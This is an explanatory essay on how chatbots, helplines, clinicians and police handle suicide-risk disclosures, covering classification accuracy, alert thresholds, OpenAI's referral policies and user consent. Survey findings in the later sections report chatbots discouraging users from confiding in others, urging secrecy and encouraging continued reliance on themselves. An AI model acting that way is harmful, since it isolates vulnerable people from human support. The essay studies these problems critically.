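Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide are neither safe nor about to act. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well software sorts such cases. A psychiatrist read 516 posts from a Reddit forum on suicide and placed each on one of four levels:

- **Indicator:** the post mentions suicide, but there is no clear sign that the writer is at risk.
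- **Ideation:** the writer is in serious distress or wishes not to exist, without a plan.
- **Behavior:** the writer is considering a method, has access to means, or shows other signs of intent.
- **Attempt:** the writer describes an attempt or is in immediate danger.

OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that developers use to flag harmful content, separated posts in the two most severe levels from those in the two mildest well, with an F1 of 0.86. Its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.395, because it often placed milder posts in the most severe level. A language model with instructions written by a psychiatrist averaged 0.562. The same psychiatrist labelled every post, so part of the gain may come from matching one person's judgement. Two colleagues relabelled 20 of the posts, and no two of the three differed by more than one level on any post.

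*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment that found a similar weakness in how chatbots respond. In 2025, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. The chatbots refused the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another.

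Newer models do somewhat better. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5.2 gave direct answers to about 90% of low-risk questions, 66% of medium-risk ones, 56% of high-risk ones and almost none of the very high-risk ones. GPT-5.1 was less consistent and answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. But this test measures which questions a chatbot will answer, and a chatbot could get that right and still misjudge how much danger a person is in.

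Krishnan and colleagues match each level to a clinical response. The second level calls for talking with the person, making a safety plan together and following up later, and a friend can help with much of this. At the highest level, the person needs emergency care, which a friend can call for but not provide. An alert to a friend may therefore be most useful in intermediate cases, where software is least reliable.

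### Why a friend, a clinician and a police officer need different thresholds

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose p is the probability that the crisis is real, B is the good an alert does if it is, and C is the harm an alert does if it isn't. On average, an alert does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If the good is nine times the harm, the system should send an alert whenever p is above 10%. If they are equal, p has to be above 50%. A flag with a 19% chance of being real would therefore justify an alert in the first case but not in the second.

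B is the difference the alert makes, which can be much smaller than the value of the life at stake. An alert does little good if the friend is asleep, or if the user has already called him.

A clinician can work with a low threshold because part of the job is to find out whether the danger is real, and a mistaken call takes some staff time and surprises the user. But the threshold can still be too low. Glasner and colleagues note that their questionnaire threshold produced many alerts about people already in treatment. They suggest calling immediately only when someone has suicidal thoughts at that moment, and otherwise offering safety planning and, where possible, involving the person's existing provider.

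The threshold for alerting a friend should probably be higher, because a false alert frightens the friend and reveals something private about the user. It could also make the user stop confiding in the chatbot or remove the contact, and the system would then miss a real crisis. Since much of this harm falls on the user, she is better placed than the company to decide how many false alarms to accept. She might want her sister to hear about any dark mood, or only about a plan to hurt herself.

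Alerting the police requires the highest threshold of the three. Officers can get to someone's home quickly and force a door, which may save a person who is about to act. But a visit to someone who isn't in danger can be frightening or humiliating, and can put them off mentioning suicide again. The software also has to detect immediate danger, which is much rarer than being suicidal, so the same detector would produce a larger share of false alarms. Clinicians in the Sona study handled 365 alerts across both groups and called emergency services once, whereas software that sent every alert straight to the police would have requested hundreds of visits.

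## Helplines, clinicians and police as the other destinations

Luis, the brother in the Trusted Contact example, can drive to Dana's flat and stay the night. But he has to sleep, he can't prescribe anything, and he has no right to break down the door if she doesn't answer. Institutions can do what he can't, but some intrude on Dana more than others. A helpline can answer overnight and may never learn her name. A clinician can prescribe but will want to assess her. The police can force entry, but they may also take her to hospital against her will.

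### Helplines

OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* tells users that the crisis lines it lists are free and don't require callers to give a name. In recent years the 988 Lifeline in the United States has answered calls in under a minute on average, whereas Luis sees an alert only after a human has reviewed it and he has looked at his phone.

The same page says research shows that talking to a crisis counsellor significantly reduces distress and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. The claim about distress has the better support. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines for *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007). The callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. Among the 380 the researchers reached again some weeks later, hopelessness and pain had fallen further.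 But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have felt better soon anyway.

People often fear that if they call, the counsellor will send the police. According to OpenAI's page, some lines make exceptions to confidentiality when a caller is in immediate, clear danger, and the listener will first try to work with the caller. The 988 Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, so the fear is mostly misplaced for someone who wants to talk through a bad night. But most callers aren't about to kill themselves, and the fear is fairly realistic for someone who is. In 2016 Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls in which the counsellor had judged the caller to be at imminent risk, and found that counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6% of them.

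Another limit of helplines is that showing people the number may not persuade many of them to call. For *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* (2021), Areán, Pratap and colleagues interviewed 62 people who had attempted suicide, all recruited through a trial for hospital patients. Thirty-three had seen links such as the one Google shows to a suicide prevention hotline, but only one had acted on it. The study probably understates how well such links work, because it would have left out anyone who called the number and never went on to attempt suicide.

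The researchers also asked participants which responses they would favour if software detected that they were at risk. A direct link to a crisis counsellor appealed to 57%, a link to friends or family to 55%, and a link to peers to 49%. A hotline number with a suggestion to call was less popular. Participants had little preference between a professional and a friend, as long as the system made the connection. The situation was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that part of the appeal of Trusted Contact may come from the alert rather than from the friend.

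A bare referral might even do harm. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some chatbots fall back on a standard hotline message mainly because this limits the developer's liability. A teenager who is opening up for the first time may feel dismissed and not try again. This is an argument rather than a finding. Several of its proponents have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and could benefit from the legal protection they propose for developers who follow good practice. They would keep referrals but have the chatbot continue talking, help the user find a realistic next step, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line, and recommend emergency care where appropriate even if the user objects.

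### Clinicians

A clinician can ask structured questions about plans, means and past attempts, and can then arrange treatment. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen et al., 2025) describes how this worked in a trial of a therapy app with 80 participants who had body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which people are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Participants answered a short weekly survey about thoughts of death and suicide. If someone reported having such thoughts several times a week or more, the system alerted a clinician, who had to telephone within 24 hours. A marked worsening of other symptoms could also trigger an alert.

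The app raised 12 alerts about 11 people, 10 of them over thoughts of death or suicide. In all but one case the clinicians reached the person within hours. They assessed the person's risk in detail and made or reviewed a safety plan. They judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of attempting suicide in the near future, and sent nobody to emergency care.

The trial excluded anyone who had had active suicidal thoughts in the previous month, so its clinicians should have seen few emergencies. Participants also left 27.5% of the questions about suicidal thoughts unanswered, and weekly surveys can miss a crisis that begins and ends between them. The trial therefore shows that clinicians can follow up promptly on a small number of worrying answers, but not how well they would handle someone in acute danger.

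Clinicians had much more trouble reaching people in the Sona study, where they reached fewer than half of those they tried. Participants in the body dysmorphic disorder trial had already met a clinician at enrolment, and those using the app had a coach, so a call from the team probably surprised them less. Professionals, like friends, may find it easier to reach someone who already knows them.

Each participant had named a friend or relative as an emergency contact, whom the team would call only if it was worried about the participant and couldn't reach them. It nearly made such a call once, when a participant didn't answer several calls and emails. The team checked the app and found that the participant was still completing exercises, so it had no grounds under its rules to call the contact. It withdrew the participant from the study because of the silence and the worsening symptoms, and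 sent referrals by email. A chatbot company could make the same check, since a user who is still chatting an hour after a flag is at least alive and awake.

In the trial, the app's home page told anyone with suicidal thoughts to go to an emergency room right away. Jaroszewski and colleagues now recommend against this, citing an expert consensus that such advice is unwarranted for many people and could harm some of them. They would rather have a clinician talk to the person first.

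No general chatbot could offer everyone a call from a clinician. If each of the roughly 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent received a half-hour call, the calls would occupy about 22,500 clinicians full time. A company could reserve clinicians for the most serious cases, but it would then depend on software to sort cases by severity, which is what the software does worst.

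### Police and welfare checks

In the search-history study, 34 of the 59 participants who discussed the idea worried about the accuracy of detection, particularly false positives and their possible consequences. One was fine with the idea if companies did it right, but added, "I wouldn't want the SWAT team to show up at my door". Another said that companies overreact because they don't understand the context, which makes people want to shut others out. Fewer participants (19) raised privacy.

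In a welfare check, police officers go to someone's home to see whether they are all right. In many places the law lets officers take the person for a psychiatric assessment. A company needs to know where the user is to send them, and a chatbot company may have little more than an email address and a rough location. Luis knows which flat is Dana's and whether she is likely to be there.

Facebook has prompted such visits for longer than the chatbot companies have. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested someone was suicidal, and its staff contacted first responders in the most serious cases. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in November 2018 that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in a year. Facebook didn't run the detection software in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Meta made more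 than 19,000 referrals in 2025, which suggests the practice has grown. These totals count referrals or people reached, and don't show how many of the people were in danger, went to hospital, or stopped posting about suicide afterwards.

These visits can be dangerous. In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check that someone close to her had requested. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife. In the United States, *The Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings has recorded signs of mental illness in roughly one in five of the people killed. Neither fact shows how risky a single welfare check is, because the database covers every kind of police encounter and the United States has no national count of welfare checks. Most visits surely end without violence, but a company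 that sends officers to thousands of homes based on a classifier and a quick human review should expect some visits to go badly, including some to people who were never in danger.

### OpenAI's line between self-harm and threats to others

For adults, OpenAI's policy on contacting the police depends on who is at risk. In 2025, the policy was that it might report threats to others, but not self-harm. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI was firmer about threats to others, writing that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. For users at risk of harming themselves, the April policy describes showing local crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or loved ones, and in the most serious cases directing them to seek emergency help. It doesn't mention OpenAI calling the police for them.

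OpenAI has a different policy for teenagers. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company will try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts, and will contact the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent. The body dysmorphic disorder trial had the reverse order, with professionals first and a friend or relative as the fallback.

There is a reasonable case for treating threats to others differently from suicide risk. A person threatened by a user never agreed to take the risk and may not know about it, so the user's privacy carries less weight. A suicidal adult can at least be consulted. But the two dangers sometimes occur together, because some people plan to kill others and then themselves.

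The Tumbler Ridge shooting tested the rule on threats to others. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small British Columbia town killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened to legislate if the company didn't improve its procedures quickly.

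On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. She said that software had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether to refer it, but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold at the time.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had lowered its threshold for referrals before the shooting. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped the company make its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a case could qualify even if the user never discussed a target, a method and a time. Global News asked OpenAI when this happened and reported no answer. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the shooter's banned account if it discovered it today. But whenever the new criteria came in, they evidently didn't lead anyone to refer that account. OpenAI learned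 of the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

The commitments that clearly came after the shooting were narrower. OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of its detection thresholds, and crisis resources suited to the user's location. In October it also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). None of this changed the policy on adults who are a danger only to themselves.

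OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or charges. As evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. No court has reached a verdict, and the farmer's lawyer denies guilt and complains that investigators received only the farmer's side of the chat. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the arrest, and presumably the referral, came before the quarter OpenAI counted. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from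 early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country.

Police can also approach OpenAI, for instance when they need a user's data urgently. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from government agencies in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. The number of requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These totals don't separate suicide from other emergencies.

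Courts may change when AI companies have to tell the police about a user. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026 and another 30 followed in September, according to the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives overruled them. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, and says the chats fell below its threshold for a referral. British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Outsiders need the logs to judge whether the reviewers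 misread the danger or the threshold was too high.

정 finds it paradoxical that, in these cases, a company that looks for dangerous conversations may carry more responsibility than one that never looks. The same could apply to suicide. If a reviewer reads that an adult intends to die tonight and OpenAI tells only a brother, a court may ask why nobody called an ambulance. That prospect gives companies a reason to refer more cases to the police than users would want. When OpenAI disclosed that it makes such referrals, a public defender quoted by Futurism also worried about confidentiality for defence lawyers, who often write about crimes as part of their job.

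### What overdose services can teach

People who use opioids alone face a similar choice between people and services, with less time to make it. Someone who stops breathing needs help within minutes, either oxygen or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Phone services such as Never Use Alone in the United States keep an operator on the line while the caller takes opioids. If the caller stops answering, the operator sends an ambulance.

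The Brave app, developed in Canada, gives the user more say. Before taking a drug, the user writes a rescue plan, which can name a friend or neighbour with naloxone instead of an ambulance. This option suits people who would rather risk an overdose than a visit from the police, who sometimes arrive with the ambulance. The person monitoring the call sees the plan only if the user stops responding, so a session that goes well reveals neither the user's address nor the rescuer's name.

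Some outcome data on rescuers who aren't professionals come from UnityPhilly, a smartphone system in Philadelphia. *Layperson reversal of opioid overdose supported by smartphone alert* (2020), by David Schwartz and colleagues, describes a year of its use. Volunteers, many of whom used opioids themselves, could signal an overdose to other volunteers nearby, and the app connected them to the emergency services. They sent nearly 300 alerts, about three in ten of which were false alarms. Volunteers gave naloxone in just over a third of the real cases, and nearly all of those people recovered. In more than half of these rescues, the volunteer acted at least five minutes before the ambulance crew.

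The volunteers did well because they were nearby and carried naloxone, whether or not they knew the person. Even a devoted brother could not have helped from two hours away. But in most of the real emergencies no volunteer gave naloxone, so it mattered that an ambulance was also coming. The system used both neighbours and an emergency service, and a chatbot could do the same when minutes count.

Suicidal crises differ in ways that limit the comparison. A person who stops answering on a monitored call is very likely in trouble, whereas a frightening sentence in a chat may be a song lyric. A volunteer with naloxone also has one clear task, while Luis has to work out what Dana needs. An ambulance that arrives with him may make her less willing to talk.

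### Laws that start with a hotline

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The law defines these chatbots broadly enough to include systems that can meet a user's social needs. When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline or text line. As enacted in October 2025, the law doesn't require the company to alert a relative, a chosen contact or the police. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also relies on referrals to crisis services, while China's rule brings in a guardian or emergency contact.

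A hotline is easy for a legislature to require. Every adult can use one, including people with no friends, and the company doesn't have to disclose anything. Companies can still add a chosen contact. But a company can comply fully without anyone getting help. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If users respond as the participants in the search-history study did, that number could be very large while few people call. Counting how many users opened the link or reached a counsellor would be more informative, but the company would have to track people at a sensitive moment.

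### Where a friend is not enough

A chosen contact can't replace an ambulance for someone who has already taken an overdose or is seriously injured. Some overdoses cause few symptoms for hours while the damage is still treatable, so a friend who visits and finds the person calm may go home reassured. Alerting a contact is also not enough when someone has a plan, has the means at hand and intends to act soon, because the contact may not see the message in time. If a weapon is involved, a friend who goes to help may be in danger too. And when the user is threatening someone else, that person's safety can't depend on how the contact reacts.

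OpenAI tells contacts to call the emergency services if the person has a plan to harm themselves or cannot stay safe, or if the contact doesn't feel safe. In its published sample of the alert, OpenAI also assures the contact that they aren't responsible for acting as a crisis responder.

Yet for an adult at risk of suicide, OpenAI's published policy leaves it to the user or the contact to call emergency services. Luis can't tell from the alert whether Dana mentioned a plan, but the reviewer who approved it has read the conversation and knows. If that reviewer believes she is about to attempt suicide, OpenAI should at least tell Luis that the danger may be immediate. If he then doesn't respond and OpenAI knows where she is, it should call an ambulance itself.

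## Suggesting that the user contact someone

Few people who mention suicide to a chatbot need an ambulance that night. For the rest, the chatbot can suggest contacting someone, which is much gentler than sending an alert. It can ask who might help, choose someone together with the user and suggest how to begin a message. The user then decides whether to send it.

### How a chatbot can help someone reach out

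When a chatbot tells a user to talk to someone they trust, the user still has to choose the person, decide how much to say and find the words, which may be too much to manage when they are distressed.

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates about what a helpful response would look like. One advocate wanted the chatbot to ask whether the user has "a place or person you can go to tomorrow for support". Another wanted it to go through the people in the user's life and work out who might be supportive. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could also draft a short request, ask whether the other person is likely to be free, or let the user rehearse something hard to say. They warn that it shouldn't assume a relationship is safe, promise a particular reaction, or treat reluctance as a failure.

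Suppose Dana says that Luis is working nights this week but her friend Priya is usually up late. The chatbot might draft a text to Priya, such as "Rough night. Are you free to talk?" Dana can send this before she has decided whether to mention suicide, but Priya may take it for a complaint about work and not answer until morning. If Dana seems to be in more danger, a plainer draft would be better, such as "I'm having suicidal thoughts and don't want to be alone tonight."

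Trusted Contact offers conversation starters before it sends any alert. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was also exploring one-click messages or calls to saved contacts, with suggested wording. These would still be suggestions, because no message or call would go out until the user pressed the button.

A user who chooses a contact in conversation during a crisis, instead of naming one months ahead, can rule out anyone who is part of the problem. Ajmani and colleagues also surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. For 40% of them, the crisis began with something distressing in a relationship, such as a family fight, a partner's infidelity or a parent's death. One respondent had nobody but a boyfriend for support, and he was the problem, so an alert to him could have made things worse.

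Suggesting that the user contact someone does little harm when the software is wrong, so a chatbot can do it on much weaker evidence than would justify an alert, and no reviewer has to read the chat first. But nobody follows up if the user closes the app without writing to anyone.

### Why people confide in a chatbot instead of a friend

A suggestion to contact someone has to overcome the user's reasons for choosing a chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues looked for these reasons on Reddit before they ran their survey. They collected 3.3 million posts from 33 communities, written between January 2023 and January 2026, and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI use and serious distress. They read 230 posts closely and listed the reasons, experiences and wishes they found. When three of the researchers independently applied the list to the same 100 posts, they often disagreed,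 so the list is more useful for writing survey questions than for counting.

They then put the questions to their 202 survey participants, just over half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most were not cut off from professional help, since 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. They could give several reasons for turning to AI:

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share of participants |
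|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

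At least 22% of the participants must have cited the fear of burdening someone without saying that they had no one to trust. A suggestion could help these people most, because they probably have someone the chatbot could suggest.

The questionnaire listed more reasons to do with relationships than with cost or access, which may have biased the answers. Ajmani and colleagues had their respondents explain their reasons in their own words, without a list to prompt them. The order of reasons changed, but 26% still feared being a burden, while 33% mentioned fear of judgement and 32% had no friend or professional available at the time.

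Some people may have no one to text when a chatbot suggests contacting a friend. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said that AI was their only source of support. Of this group, 70% had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants. A chatbot that asks these users who could help them needs another option to offer, such as a peer support group, if they answer "nobody".

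### What an odds ratio of two means

Varadarajan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.00 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49) for the link between a chatbot's suggestions of a friend, relative or peer and contact with a trusted person. For suggestions of professional or crisis support, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.59 to 1.39).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 25% of people contact a friend, the odds are 25 to 75, or one to three. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to two to three, which means that 40% make contact, which is less than twice as many people. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and 0.91 is close to that, but its interval is wide and includes both a moderate rise in the odds and a fairly large fall.

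The figure of 2.00 is also hard to convert into a number of people, because Varadarajan and colleagues don't state how much more often a chatbot had to suggest contacting a friend for the odds to double. The increase could be one step on their scale, from "rarely" to "sometimes", or it could be larger.

The association also does not show that the suggestions worked. People with a close friend may be more likely both to get the suggestion and to contact someone regardless. People who did call are also more likely to remember the suggestion. Some people give high ratings to everything in a questionnaire, but that explanation looks less likely. Participants rated both kinds of suggestion on the same scale and in the same part of the survey, so this habit should have raised both odds ratios.

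The weak result for professional help, on the other hand, could hide a real benefit. Chatbots presumably recommend crisis lines most often to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to contact anyone.

Stranger still, suggestions to contact a friend or peer were more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to contact a professional were. Perhaps friends persuaded users to see a professional. Or perhaps people who are open to one kind of help are also open to others, and tend to have conversations in which a chatbot suggests contacting a friend. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations, but a company could do so by randomly varying which suggestion users see and later asking whom they had contacted.

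Among participants who had seen a chatbot suggest contacting a friend, relative or peer, 73.7% said that a chatbot should do this, 24.0% said it depends on the situation, and 2.3% said it shouldn't. But 14.4% of all participants said that a chatbot had discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping something secret. A button for texting a friend won't help much if the chatbot has been advising the user to keep quiet.

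### What people at higher risk prefer

Of the six replies to a suicidal disclosure that the same participants ranked, three offered crisis resources or a human at once:

- show standard crisis resources immediately
- acknowledge the person, then show the resources
- connect the person to a human immediately

The other three kept the conversation going:

- ask a few questions about safety, then tailor the help
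- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay while offering options
- continue talking, and give resources only on request or if danger becomes clear

For each participant, Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the replies offering resources or a handoff from the average rank of the conversational replies. The score can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a handoff. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

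A score near zero means that the highest-risk group had no overall preference, not that they rejected outside help. Some of them may have wanted it strongly and others not at all, since a divided group and an indifferent one can have the same average.

People at higher risk were relatively more favourable to replies that discussed what kind of help the person wanted. This is mildly encouraging for suggesting a contact, because helping someone decide whom to text fits easily into such a conversation. However, none of the six replies mentioned a friend.

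If a company asks the general public whether a chatbot should bring in another person, it will probably get a more enthusiastic answer than it would from the people the alerts are for. Still, participants might feel differently about someone they had chosen themselves, such as a brother. What people prefer may also differ from what keeps them alive, since someone who wants to die may rank human contact last because it could stop them.

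### Chatbots as a bridge to other people

Ajmani and colleagues argue that a chatbot should be a bridge to human support. They borrow a model of behaviour change in which people recognise a problem, prepare to do something about it, and then act. They think that someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis already wants help but may not be ready to ask a person for it. A helpline number is useful only to someone who is ready to act. A person can prepare by naming one friend to contact and practising the first sentence they would say.

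One of the advocates interviewed had used this approach in public health. She had designed an online quiz for people undecided about getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases. Each question taught them something about testing, and the answers led them towards a clinic.

The survey gives this idea a little support. After the crisis conversation they described, 18% of respondents talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 20% sought professional care, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated advice frustrating and went to sleep.

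But 18% of 53 people is only about ten, and some of them might have talked to a friend without any chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, so respondents may have been more willing than most to seek help. Nearly four in five were satisfied with the conversation. Only four described active suicidal thoughts, so the survey is weak evidence of whether chatbots lead people to contact someone in the crises that would trigger an alert. The responses date from May and June 2025, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

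Kaveladze and colleagues make a broader case for helping users act for themselves. All ten researchers who ran the survey also worked on this argument, so the two are not independent. The argument models the chatbot on the community helper, a teacher, religious leader or peer who has learned to notice warning signs, listen, and connect someone with support. Programmes that train these helpers start with people others already turn to when in trouble, and many people now turn to a chatbot. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking with the user before and during any referral, and tell the user that trained humans are more reliable.

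The comparison with a teacher has limits, because a teacher knows the pupil, may know the family, and will see the pupil again. A chatbot may also have been playing a very different role. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has spent months as a young person's zany alien friend. It would be jarring if it suddenly became a sober adviser, and inappropriate if it handled a suicidal crisis in character.

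Keeping the user talking can also work against getting them to talk to someone else. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 77.2% of participants said a chatbot had encouraged them to keep talking to it. Those who saw this more often tended to rely on AI more and to use it in place of other people, although both correlations were weak. One participant, who found it hard to stop using AI, wrote that they had pushed people away "with the excuse of not wanting to burden them".

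Ajmani and colleagues propose that chatbots notice when someone keeps describing crises and avoiding people, and gently encourage them to contact someone. They accept that this kind of bridging conversation may be the wrong response when someone needs help immediately. It also takes time, which a user who is about to act may not have.

### Whether a chatbot can overcome the fear of being a burden

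Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide see themselves as a burden, and that she wasn't sure a bot could help someone overcome their internal barriers to reaching out. She was talking about Trusted Contact, but her doubt also applies when an AI suggests that the user contact someone.

Perceived burdensomeness is much more than not wanting to worry a friend. Many people who aren't suicidal hesitate to call someone at midnight. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their question didn't measure the deeper belief, so we can't assume that all of the 62.4% who didn't want to burden anyone hold it. A chatbot can probably do more about ordinary hesitation, such as by suggesting a ten-minute call tomorrow instead of a visit tonight.

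It could also tell the user, truthfully, that people tend to underestimate how willing others are to help. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), found this in six experiments with 2,118 people. In one of them, visitors to a botanical garden had to ask either a companion or a stranger to take their picture. Beforehand, they predicted how the other person would feel, and afterwards the helpers gave their own ratings, on scales from 0 to 10:

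| Person asked to take the picture | Willingness expected | Willingness reported | Inconvenience expected | Inconvenience reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.68 | 9.29 | 2.36 | 0.63 |
| Stranger | 7.51 | 9.00 | 3.28 | 0.71 |

People who expected to cause more inconvenience also felt more anxious about asking, so correcting that expectation might make asking easier. But people already judged their companions' willingness quite accurately, so there is less to correct when the helper is a friend. The favour was also a very small one, taking a photograph.

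In a study closer to real life, Zhao and Epley asked people to recall a favour they had asked for or been asked for, often involving friends or family. Independent raters judged that these favours took moderate effort. People who had asked for help rated the helper's inconvenience at 2.92 on average, and people who had helped rated their own at 2.33. The two groups were describing different favours, but the gap was much smaller than in the garden. The gap might shrink further, or reverse, when the favour is sitting up all night with someone who wants to die.

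In experiments they describe in Scientific American, researchers asked people to reveal a negative secret, which could be as minor as eating chocolate after a partner had gone to bed or as serious as infidelity. People expected harsher judgement than they received, including from friends, relatives and romantic partners. A suicidal thought is a different kind of secret, though, because it alarms the listener and may lead them to call someone else.

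Even good evidence that people are willing to help might not sway someone who is convinced she is a burden. Dana may be sure that Luis would come at once, but be troubled that he would lose another night's sleep over her. Telling her how gladly he would do it could make her feel worse. Asking what she would want Luis to do if he were in trouble might help more than a statistic, because it lets her judge the burden from his side.

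The friend may also be reluctant to reach out. The experiments in *Too Reluctant to Reach Out* included 120 students who sent messages of support to people they knew and underestimated how positively the recipients would respond. If Luis has noticed that Dana is quiet, he may be waiting for her to say something while she tries not to bother him. A suggestion can only encourage Dana to contact him first, whereas an alert gives Luis a reason to call.

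## Consent from the user and from the contact

When a chatbot suggests that Dana text her brother Luis, she consents by pressing send. An automatic alert goes out without her doing anything at that moment, so she has to have consented earlier, for example by filling in a form. The alert also affects Luis, who will get frightening news about his sister and may not want to be her contact.

An alert can involve four consents. The user can agree in advance, when she names a contact, and again in the crisis, just before the system sends the message. The contact can agree to take on the role and to stay in it, which in practice means being free to leave.

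The table compares Trusted Contact and ordinary suggestions with three other arrangements. The University of Bristol asks students whom staff may contact if staff are worried about them. China makes users of companion services name a guardian or emergency contact. A new mental health law for England and Wales lets patients choose a "nominated person" to represent them.

| Design | User agrees in advance | User agrees in the crisis | Contact agrees to the role | Contact can leave |
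|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to text a friend | Not needed | Yes, by sending the text | Not needed | Can choose not to reply |
| Trusted Contact | Yes | No, but ChatGPT warns her | Yes | Yes, through OpenAI's support staff |
| Bristol's opt-in scheme | Yes, every year | No, but staff normally tell her | No formal step | Only if the student changes the contact |
| China's companion rule | Must name someone to use the service | No | No provision | No provision |
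| Nominated person | Yes, in writing with a witness | Not needed; the role continues | Yes, in writing | Yes, by resigning |

### Asking every student

Bristol introduced its scheme as part of its response to several student suicides. The Office for Students' *Implementing a whole-institution approach to mental health and wellbeing* describes how it works. At registration, and again at the start of each academic year, students say whether the university may contact a parent, guardian or friend if it has serious concerns about their wellbeing. These could include a mental health crisis, a hospital emergency, or a student who has stopped attending and doesn't answer messages.

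Nearly all Bristol University students agree to let the university notify their emergency contact. An early report, HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides*, said that 94% had agreed and that the university had contacted the parents of 36 students that academic year. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) analysed the records of about 30,000 students a year and found that 91.2% opted in for 2020 and 90.4% for 2021. The university uses this permission sparingly, and a small group of senior staff decides each case, according to Universities UK's *Suicide-safer universities* (2022). They involved a contact 98 times in 2021–22, or about three times for every thousand students.

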